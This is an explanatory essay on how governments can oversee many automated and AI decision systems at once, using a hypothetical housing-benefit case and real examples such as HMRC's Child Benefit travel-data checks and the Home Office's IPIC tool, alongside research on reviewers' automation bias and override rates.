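# Human oversight when a government runs many AI systems at once

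## What human oversight of many government AI systems involves

Human oversight is the work, assigned to people, of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm from its use. In government, these systems recommend who should receive a benefit, flag claims that look fraudulent, or suggest which files an official should open first. Many of them learn patterns from past cases. Others only compare two databases or apply fixed rules, but they are included here because checking their output is much the same job. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, likewise covers automated systems "whether AI-based or not".

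Governments tend to respond to worries about AI systems by promising that a person will stay involved. That promise is fairly easy to keep with one system and a few dozen cases a week. A government that runs hundreds of systems has to specify who is involved and what they can see and change.

### One application, several overseers

Suppose Anna applies to a ministry of social affairs for a housing benefit. She declares a monthly income of €1,400. The tax authority's record shows €2,900 for the latest month because it includes a lump sum of back pay. The ministry's system compares the two figures and recommends refusal.

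A reviewer is an official who checks individual outputs like this one. "Overseer" is a broader term for anyone with a duty to monitor and intervene, whether in Anna's case, the housing system or everything the ministry runs. The arrangement is called "human in the loop" if a reviewer must approve each refusal before it takes effect, and "human on the loop" if the system sends the refusal itself while an official watches the results and can step in.

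Definitions of "human in the loop" vary. The European Commission's expert group described it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", in guidelines summarised in Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. This is weaker than requiring human approval, because the capability can go unused. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, base the choice of oversight on risk, with a human in the loop where an output may do serious harm and a human on the loop where the risk is low. They add a human in command, who keeps the final say over the system as a whole. Under their scheme, refusing someone housing money would presumably require a human in the loop.

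### Understanding and power

To intervene, an overseer must understand enough to see that action is required and must have the power to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call these epistemic access and causal power. Neither is much use alone. If a reviewer suspects that Anna's €2,900 includes back pay but the software has no override button, the reviewer cannot stop the refusal. Adding the button does not help if the screen shows only "income above limit", because the reviewer then has no reason to use it.

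*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks both capacities down further. For the overseer to understand a case, the relevant information has to be available, and she has to notice it and read it correctly. In Anna's case, that requires a payslip in the file, a screen that makes it easy to find, and enough knowledge of payroll to tell back pay from an undeclared second job. For power, the paper separates the overseer's own capability (permission, skill and willingness) from whether the intervention is feasible at that moment, given its cost and the time it takes.

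People can have formal authority over a system without having real control over it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. An override that the system erases in its next nightly run would be another example. According to the EDPS, Poland's public employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers had the authority to change the category. But they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

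The Polish managers' behaviour points to two further conditions in Sterz and colleagues' account. The overseer needs self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it through, and fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together suffice for moral responsibility. A reviewer who lacks one of these three may be the wrong person to blame for a decision, even if her name is on it.

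*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection authority (the ICO), asks for reviewers with the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge a decision. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion piece on US agencies, argues that someone must also have the power to suspend the system itself. Reviewers of single cases rarely have that power and probably should not use it because of one unusual case, so it should be held at a different level.

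### Three layers in a ministry

Gaube and colleagues describe at least three such levels, which they call layers.

Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. In the ministry, the reviewer handling Anna's file does this and passes difficult cases to a team leader. Both can override a recommendation or hold it back.

In systemic oversight, the manager responsible for the housing system and the ministry's data analysts would look for patterns over days or weeks. They can notice, without reading Anna's payslips, that refusals have risen among people with irregular pay. They can then change a threshold, retrain the model or switch it off.

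Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The ministry would assign this to its data protection officer, its internal auditors and whoever manages the supplier contract. They check whether the pattern the analysts found breaks a rule, and they can demand a fix or a halt.

Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring example that shows this division clearly. An AI system scores recorded job interviews, and poor audio combined with a foreign accent leads to bad transcripts and lower scores. A hiring manager can disregard one applicant's score. A technician can see that a whole group's scores have shifted and stop the scoring. A compliance officer judges whether the shift amounts to unfair treatment. Each depends on reports from the others. If Anna's reviewer overrides the refusal and tells nobody, the next applicant with back pay gets the same recommendation, and that applicant's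 reviewer may be more hurried. The exercise also exposed a weakness in the hiring set-up, in which two designated overseers could each assume that the other was watching.

The framework came out of a research seminar in 2025, and its co-authors tested it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. That exercise is evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but not that three layers of oversight reduce harm. None of the four cases is a ministry with dozens of systems, and Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many models interact. The layers also cover only one task at a time, so a ministry with 40 systems would have 40 sets of layers and would still need someone to oversee the systems as a whole.

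### From dataset to final action

Overseers look across systems because a recommendation depends on earlier steps and can affect later ones. Its recommendation flow is the path from input data through the system and the reviewer to an action and any later system. A point of intervention is a step at which someone with the necessary information and authority can still change, delay or stop the outcome. Anna's application has at least six points of intervention.

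| Step | What happens | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dataset | The employer reports Anna's pay and the tax authority stores it | A data officer at the tax authority can correct the entry or mark it as back pay |
| 2. Transfer | The ministry imports the record and matches it to her application | The import team can hold back records that look wrong |
| 3. Recommendation | The system compares the two incomes and recommends refusal | The system's manager can send all such conflicts to a person with time to investigate |
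| 4. Review | The reviewer sees the recommendation | The reviewer can ask for payslips and override |
| 5. Action | The ministry refuses the benefit | A team leader can delay the letter, and an appeals officer can reverse the decision |
| 6. Later system | A fraud-detection system takes the refusal as an input | The fraud team can discard the flag, if it knows where the flag came from |

The third step is close to an example in the EDPS's paper, which recommends that a welfare system alert a person when income records conflict with declared income, and hand over the case where necessary. The paper also warns against assuming that systems do this on their own, since many have no mechanism for it.

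How much an intervention repairs depends on the step at which it happens. An override at step 4 corrects the outcome of this application but leaves the tax record unchanged, so next month's run may well produce the same refusal. A successful appeal after step 5 gets Anna her money late, but the flag at step 6 remains unless someone withdraws it too.

In a recent British case, a flow of data between government departments lost one of its checks. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, and it wanted to use international travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find claimants who might have moved abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes a pilot in 2024 and a first rollout in August 2025. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it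 paused in October to sort out emerging problems. According to Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, the rollout had dropped an early check against Pay As You Earn data, the payroll records through which British employers deduct income tax. A current payroll record is reasonable evidence that a claimant still works in the country.

The travel records included airline bookings that nobody had used, in one case because a child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC stopped payments to around 23,800 families, of whom about 13,700, or 58%, lost them incorrectly. About 9,600 others were ineligible, so the match did identify some of the families HMRC was looking for. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC began a second rollout in March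 2026 with changes and closer control.

### What shows only across systems

Travel data can be adequate for border control but poor evidence of where a family lives. Many people in Northern Ireland cross the land border to fly from Dublin, and The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes households there that came under suspicion after short trips. Someone who knows both what the border department collects and what HMRC will infer from it can spot this kind of mismatch. An overseer responsible only for the benefit checks sees a database match and perhaps a savings figure. HMRC put the scheme's return at 14 to 1, against the 3 to 1 that the Treasury and Cabinet Office usually expect as a minimum, but nobody could have inferred the 13,700 wrong suspensions from that ratio.

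Shared data can also lead several systems to make the same error. Suppose three systems use Anna's tax record, which contains a misleading entry, to decide on her housing benefit, child allowance and free school meals. Three reviewers each see one plausible refusal. If one of them checks the other two results for reassurance, she will find that all three systems agree, but only because they relied on the same entry.

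When many government functions share a model, a fault can be too small to notice in any one function but clear in their combined figures. Suppose 40 functions (administrative tasks such as housing benefit or parking permits) run on the same supplier's model, and each handles 500 recommendations a day. Reviewers normally reject or change 5% of them, a share known as the override rate. That is 25 overrides a day per function, and chance alone typically moves the figure by about 5 in either direction. An update to the model then makes one more recommendation in a hundred wrong, and reviewers catch every one of these errors. Each function now records 30 overrides a day, which its manager can't distinguish from normal variation. The daily total across all 40 rises from 1,000 to 1,200, while chance typically moves it by only about 31, so an official who sees the total can detect the change on the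 first day.

The remaining link is one system's output feeding another, as at Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) cites a report that the authority was using about 60 models in 2019 to flag possible fraud, on data merged from many public registers. One of them, the "Model Abroad", scores how strong a person's ties to other countries are. The documents Amnesty obtained indicate that the score does not identify fraud directly, but it narrows the search for cases to investigate, so Amnesty calls it a de facto indicator. The authority rejects Amnesty's wider charge of social scoring and says its controls are proportionate and lawful. It also refused to provide the data needed to test the models for bias, so outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute over their effects. Either way, an investigator who opens one of these cases would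 need to know about the earlier score to judge why the household was selected.

Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are "fragmented across systems". Forty functions make 780 pairs, and eighty make 3,160. Most of these pairs will be unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones are related. The official with that overview is badly placed to judge Anna's payslip, so a government needs both kinds of overseer.

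### The review load

Keeping a human in the loop for the same 40 functions means checking 20,000 recommendations a day, at 500 per function. If a proper check takes 6 minutes, that is 2,000 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 286 reviewers for 7 hours each. If the government employs 40 reviewers, one per function, they have 280 hours a day between them, or about 50 seconds per recommendation.

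Six minutes is an assumption, but not a generous one for opening the tax record, comparing it with payslips and writing down a reason. At 2 minutes, the government would still need 96 reviewers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals. If all 20,000 decisions fell into that class, having two people spend 6 minutes each on every decision would double the workload to 4,000 hours and require 572 reviewers.

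In 50 seconds, a reviewer can read the recommendation and perhaps open one document. Under that pressure, the reviewer can easily fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Approval of this kind may not legally count as human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidance that a decision remains solely automated if someone routinely applies the output without actually influencing the result.

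The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and for reviewers who have no other tasks while they review. At 6 minutes a check, the maximum is 70 a day per reviewer. Forty reviewers can then check 2,800 of the day's 20,000 recommendations, or 14%, and the other 17,200 either wait or take effect unread. If they wait, the backlog reaches 86,000 in a working week. If they take effect, the government has at best a human on the loop for six in seven recommendations, however it describes the arrangement publicly. Hiring more reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because the checklist treats a system that needs frequent human correction as unfit for use.

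A more promising idea is to spend the 6 minutes on the cases where the system is least certain. Sterz and colleagues describe one way to do this, called conformal prediction. The system proposes a set of answers that has a preset probability of containing the right one. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes through automatically. If it holds several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, this has made the combined decisions more accurate. It would not obviously help Anna, because her recorded income of €2,900 is well over the limit and the system would have little uncertainty about her case. The ministry would catch her case if it sent every conflict between declared and recorded income to a reviewer, but reviewers would then also have to check everyone who has just had a pay rise.

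## What surveys and experiments show about human reviewers

Giving Anna's reviewer 6 minutes instead of 50 seconds helps only if the reviewer can then tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared what 41 policy documents from around the world expected of the people involved with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people cannot reliably do any of the things the policies ask.

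Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies to reviewers, but not to the manager who watches refusals across the whole housing system.

### What governments ask of reviewers

Twenty of the 41 documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Many follow Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which (with exceptions) gives people a right to avoid solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Twelve let the affected person ask for a human to look at the decision afterwards. Another fourteen stress discretion, meaning that the official may depart from the algorithm's recommendation. Ten of those concern American risk-assessment tools for courts and child welfare. The last seven call for "meaningful"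 human involvement without defining it precisely. Green finds three conditions in them: the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information herself.

These proportions are weak evidence about policy worldwide, because Green searched for recent laws and news stories and deliberately added papers on the American tools. The collection was also made before the EU adopted its AI Act, so it includes the Act only as a proposal. But his objections to each approach still apply.

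An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "approve". The ban also misses many of the most controversial systems, because a human usually already makes the final decision in courts and child welfare. A right to human review after a decision depends on the affected person knowing about it and finding time to use it, perhaps while struggling to pay rent.

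Green cites evidence that people misjudge when to use their discretion. Police officers in London believed that facial-recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Making human involvement "meaningful" doesn't obviously help. In some experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it.

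Most of this research is dated. It runs from studies of industrial automation in the 1980s to studies of risk scores around 2021, and some of the experiments used laypeople instead of officials. Green reviews the research in prose and does not estimate how large the effects are.

### Where screeners caught the errors

Green's survey also includes a contrary result. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a predictive tool. The tool estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years because of abuse or neglect, and workers see its score when they decide which reports to investigate.

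He gives this half a sentence, which seems too little for a field result about public employees doing their actual job. Unlike in the weak set-ups, supervisors in the county had full discretion over the screening decision, staff were trained, and an override required a written reason and a supervisor's approval. Staff also heard the caller's account, so they had a reason to distrust a low score if the caller had just described an injured child. Anna's reviewer has no such reason, because the screen shows only "income above limit".

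Advisers in Poland's employment service also had the formal power to override, but far less support in using it. The contrast suggests that reviewers' information and working conditions matter a good deal, although evidence from one county with one tool can't show which of them made the difference. It does count against the strongest reading of Green, that people simply lack the ability to oversee algorithms. Green himself treats the upper limit of human oversight as an open empirical question, and he cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Software can just as easily have the opposite effect, by making it quicker to accept a suggestion than to reject it.

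### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory adviser

A larger experiment tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, and most of them worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

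Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend to. The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had taken part in two tasks earlier that year. They had spent five minutes adding up numbers and had played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

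The researchers split the professionals into three groups. One group of 460 chose alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

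Even so, people followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. When the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed the overall result. People who chose alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans did not. The generic AI, which was discriminatory, reversed the gender bias. The group that used it discriminated against women and Italians, even though people in it mostly seemed to ignore the advice.

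The Commission's own summaries sound very different, but both are accurate. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. The group with the generic AI made 5,724 choices (477 people, 12 choices each), so a slight influence on each choice was enough to reverse the average, even though it was too small for anyone to notice in their own 12 pairs.

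Gaudeul and colleagues call what they observed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject algorithmic advice, and say they found no automation bias. That label fits the 55% figure better than it fits the reversal on gender. They also conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it agreed with their own preferences. This is somewhat at odds with their finding that personal preferences influenced choices no more with an AI than without one.

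Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and they complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out. A ministry could give its reviewers both the guidance and the feedback.

The experiment has limits as evidence about government. The participants were not civil servants, they were paid for performance rather than fairness, and they had only a short profile of each applicant. A benefits officer can get more information, such as a payslip, if she has time to request it.

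### Agreement that suits the reviewer

Several studies have found that reviewers defer to machines selectively, rather than across the board as automation bias would suggest. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Those experiments found no sign of automation bias. But when the experimenters varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants tended to accept predictions of poor performance for teachers from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

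Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) similarly found, in *‘Just like I thought’*, that officials who deal directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

This may be worse for oversight than plain deference. Suppose a housing system wrongly refuses 100 people, 50 with regular pay and 50 with irregular pay. The reviewer tends to distrust people with irregular pay, so she catches 40 of the errors in the first group and 10 in the second. Her review halves the number of wrong refusals, but 40 of the 50 that remain affect people with irregular pay, whereas the system's own errors were split equally between the groups. The ministry would find this only if it broke the overrides down by group, which Green recommends doing to look for racial disparities.

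### What happens after months of use

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, while an official may work with the same system for years. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research on repeated use. When a system gave people direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through, they relied on it more over time and became worse at spotting even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. His article is an opinion piece without sample sizes or figures, so it is weak evidence, but it is plausible that people who see a system give the right answer 99 times in a row come to think checking is a waste of effort.

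People may also lose the skill that checking requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents, systems that carry out several steps towards a goal, including actions in other systems. Agents often ask users to approve a step, and after enough requests users stop reading them closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Users who see the system's answer before forming their own view are also more likely to agree with it. And the more the system does, the less practice users get at the task they are supposed to be checking, a problem engineers have known about since the 1980s.

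Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their recent evidence comes from software developers and other users of chatbots and coding tools. Benefits officers may lose their skills at a different rate. The concern still applies to them, because officials who were good reviewers when a system arrived had usually spent years deciding cases by hand, and their successors may never have done so. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, and arranging work so that they keep their expertise. These measures all take time, which ministries usually buy AI systems to save.

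### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Relins and Birks argue that for some kinds of AI this conflict is unavoidable. Their 2026 preprint on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, has not yet been peer reviewed. They distinguish narrow AI, built for one task, from general-purpose AI, meaning large language models that will attempt almost any task a user can describe.

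They think human review of narrow AI is workable. The system produces a score or a flag with a known error rate, and the officer adds context that the system lacks, without having to repeat the calculation. Anna's case is an example, because her reviewer adds the payslip.

By contrast, when a language model reads a case file and writes the assessment itself, the officer can find a mistake only if she already knows what the correct assessment would say or works it out from the file. She then either didn't need the model or has done the job it was supposed to do for her. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can have the full savings in time only to the extent that it relaxes the checking.

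As an invented example, suppose an officer takes 120 minutes to read a file and write an assessment. With a model's draft, she needs 10 minutes to read the draft and another 90 to verify it against the file, which saves her 20 minutes, or 17%. If she reads the draft without verifying it, she saves 110 minutes, or 92%.

Officers could verify one draft in five and only read the rest. The average time per draft would be 28 minutes (10 for reading, plus a fifth of 90), and the force would still save 77% of the time. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, there are 50 such drafts in every 1,000. A random fifth will contain about 10 of them, so at least 40 will get through. If the force can predict which drafts are risky, and the fifth it chooses contains 60% of the errors, officers can find 30 and let 20 through.

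The argument holds for any single file, but it is too strong for a whole caseload. A force can check some drafts properly and still keep most of the time saved, but it cannot honestly tell all 1,000 people that an officer verified what the model wrote about them. How well this works depends on choosing the right drafts to check, and Relins and Birks reasonably argue that the generality of these models hides where the failures cluster. The force can check a random sample without knowing where they cluster and use it to estimate the error rate, but it will miss most of the individual errors.

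Checking work can sometimes be much quicker than doing it. If each sentence in the draft cites a page in the file, the officer can look up those pages in a few minutes and catch anything the model invented. But even if every sentence is accurate, the draft could omit an earlier report that would change the conclusion, and she would have to read the file to find it.

Whether the tool helps also depends on how often officers make serious errors without AI, which the force would have to measure before buying it. If they make one in 8% of assessments, 1,000 files contain 80 errors, and even the unchecked AI drafts, with 50, are an improvement. If they make one in 3%, the files contain only 30 errors, and using AI drafts with one in five checked at random leaves the public worse off, because 40 errors remain.

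There is some evidence on this comparison for narrow predictions. Green, who is not an enthusiast for these systems, cites studies in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately and more fairly than public servants did. The professionals who chose alone in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were hardly neutral either. For written assessments, Relins and Birks would answer that the comparison can't be made because there is no agreed standard for a correct assessment. That seems right when a summary misleads through its emphasis, but too pessimistic for errors that two officers would both recognise, such as a wrong date or a missing allegation.

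Even if officers and a model performed equally well on average, that would not be enough to compare them, because officers make different mistakes from one another, while a flaw in one model can affect everyone whose file has the same feature. Relins and Birks recommend using narrow tools where available and pausing the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until there are methods for evaluating them on specific police tasks. The case for a pause is much weaker in an office where mistakes are easy to find and reverse.

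### What an override rate can show

Ministries rarely run experiments on their reviewers, but they can easily count how often reviewers override a system. A very low override rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping. Green notes that guidance from European data protection authorities and the ICO encourages people to read it that way, by warning against reviewers who agree with the system too often.

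The difficulty is that the override rate mixes together how good the system is and how good the reviewers are. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they also override. Then:

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Three hypothetical housing offices each handle 1,000 recommendations. For simplicity, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and overriding a correct one always produces a wrong decision.

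| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers override | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Correct ones that reviewers override | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 84 | 100 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, although A's reviewers catch nearly every error in a good system and B's reviewers miss most of the errors in a bad one. Office C's reviewers have increased the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 100, yet their override rate is by far the highest and might impress an auditor looking for independent judgement.

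Review reduces errors only if *e* × *d* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of its correct recommendations that they override. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers override more than about 3.2% of the correct recommendations. If the system improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.6%. This is one reason human review can fail even with conscientious staff. It is also a reason not to set a minimum number of overrides, because reviewers under pressure to disagree will mostly override correct recommendations.

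The override rate also depends on what managers permit. Where some managers forbid overrides, as in the Polish employment service, an auditor who found few overrides would learn something about the managers but very little about whether the advisers agreed with the categories. A sudden fall in the rate, or a reviewer who approves 400 cases a day without an override, is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show the cause.

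The ministry can distinguish office A from office B only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. In Anna's case, a payslip shows this. In other cases there may be no agreed answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, where it is unclear whether an overseer must accept the software provider's interpretation of fairness or may apply another. It is hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision when the correct outcome is unknown, and the paper suggests that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

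Many organisations will prefer a checklist that records whether the reviewer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this with testing whether people detect bad outputs and correct them accurately. All three housing offices could pass the checklist, so telling them apart would require a test on cases with known answers.

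### Justifying a system before adopting it

Green also argues that promising human review when nobody has done such a test makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts the blame for its errors to junior staff.

Green's legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

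Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The officers could have been more careful, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

In the first stage of Green's alternative, an agency must justify a system in writing before adopting it. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the technology became, and critics put police facial recognition in that group. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision requires a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, the decision should stay entirely with people. If the decision follows clear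 rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the two mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should use the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

The decision on Anna's housing benefit depends mostly on rules, so it requires fairly little discretion. But a system that counts back pay as ordinary income is not very trustworthy, so this is one of the mixed cases. The ministry would have to show that its reviewers decide better with the system than without it. Green suggests testing this in the laboratory, first with laypeople because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The ministry would also have to plan how to monitor its reviewers after launch.

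In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and has to respond to public comments.

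This would have forced someone in Detroit to defend the 96% figure in public before the arrest. It would also be slow. A government that put 300 systems a year through the procedure would have to make more than one decision every working day, and hurried approvals would recreate the reviewer's problem at a higher level. Green would limit the procedure to high-stakes uses, which helps only if officials can recognise them in advance. Relins and Birks doubt that they can. An AI summary of an incident report looks like an administrative convenience, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether a child is at risk.

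## The Home Office tool that recommends immigration cases

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in British immigration enforcement. It presents IPIC as workflow software that saves staff from searching through records for the next case to work on. But Privacy International, a London campaign group, argues that the tool pushes officials towards decisions as serious as deportation.

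The Home Office released much of what outsiders know about IPIC only when asked. In October 2023 a man filed a freedom of information request for the tool's impact assessment and training materials. He received redacted user guides a year later, after complaining to the ICO, which enforces freedom of information law. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) on his complaint contains the fullest official description of the tool.

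### How IPIC selects and ranks people

IPIC applies business rules that the Home Office writes itself, and does not learn from past cases. Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, and recommends which immigration action a caseworker could consider next. Each rule runs on the widest possible pool of records. Managers then narrow the results to suit their priorities, and caseworkers get them in ranked order.

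The tool's real rules are secret, so this example uses an invented one. The rule selects people whose last application failed, who have no appeal pending and who have a passport on file, and it recommends considering their return to their home country. Suppose 600 people match and a manager narrows the list to one region, which leaves 80. A caseworker opens the file at the top, reads it, and accepts or rejects the recommendation. If her team has time for only 40 files, the ranking determines which 40 they review, and nobody looks at the rest.

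The data come from across immigration enforcement and, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, include records of detention, health and vulnerability, and information from the GPS tags that some people wear on immigration bail. A rule could use health data to protect people by excluding anyone who is seriously ill, but only if the record is right. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which the Home Office had listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If the passport on file belongs to someone else, the invented rule selects the wrong person and the recommendation still looks reasonable.

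The two sides also disagree about which decisions IPIC affects. The Home Office told the ICO that it does not use the business rules for visa applications, removal directions, or decisions to grant bail or set its conditions. Privacy International found that the training materials mention bail conditions, returns, and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens keep their right to live in the UK after Brexit. Both accounts could be true if IPIC prompts a caseworker to review someone's bail conditions without proposing what they should be.

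The Home Office's descriptions of IPIC are not entirely consistent. In one place, it says the tool only recommends which case to work on first. Elsewhere, it says that a caseworker who accepts a recommendation is confirming that the immigration action is appropriate, which goes well beyond agreeing to open a file.

### Accepting and rejecting a recommendation

Caseworkers have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International, which found both differences in the disclosed documents, argues that they push officials towards accepting recommendations.

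Suppose a caseworker handles 40 recommendations a day at 10 minutes each and doubts 10 of them. Explaining a rejection takes 3 minutes, so rejecting all 10 adds half an hour, enough time for three more cases. Accepting them requires no explanation, which gives her a practical reason to accept, in addition to any automation bias she may have.

The Home Office says that accepting a recommendation has no effect on the person until a member of staff also enters the action in the main casework system. If that takes 5 minutes, accepting a recommendation takes longer than rejecting it. The extra step also gives staff another chance to stop a mistake, but how much this helps depends on whether the person making the entry thinks about the case again or simply copies across a choice that someone has already made. Entering an action may also feel different from explaining a rejection, because only the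 entry moves the case forward.

Requiring a reason for disagreement can be reasonable. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County also had to give one, and they still overrode many of their tool's errors, but they could base their reasons on the caller's account. An IPIC caseworker who has only a vague sense that a record looks odd has a harder time giving a reason, especially if she can't see which conditions the person met.

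The difference in the time allowed for changes is harder to assess. It may have an innocent explanation, such as a need to settle accepted actions quickly so that other teams can proceed. But if a medical report arrives after the period for changing an acceptance has ended, the caseworker may still be able to stop the action in the main system, while IPIC still shows that she thought it appropriate. Anyone who later studied only IPIC's records would count the case as agreement with the recommendation.

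The missing explanations cause a larger problem for a later overseer. Suppose IPIC makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong. Caseworkers reject 50, including 40 of the wrong ones. The overseer gets 50 explanations, which are useful for repairing the rules. The other 20 wrong recommendations are among the 950 that caseworkers accepted without explanation. Reopening all 950 files at 20 minutes each would take about 317 hours.

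Without reasons for acceptances, the overseer also can't distinguish a caseworker who read the file and agreed from one who clicked without reading. And a manager who reads the explanations will spend her time examining the staff who disagreed with the tool. Asking for a reason for both acceptances and rejections would remove that imbalance. But at one minute each, writing reasons for the 950 acceptances would take almost 16 hours, and many would probably be stock phrases.

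The Home Office told the freedom of information requester that it checks all data and business rules annually, using a random sample from a feature or rule. This could find a badly written rule or a bad data feed, but it would not necessarily show whether caseworkers catch errors, because it samples data rather than their decisions. A rule that starts to go wrong just after its annual check could also run for most of a year before the next one.

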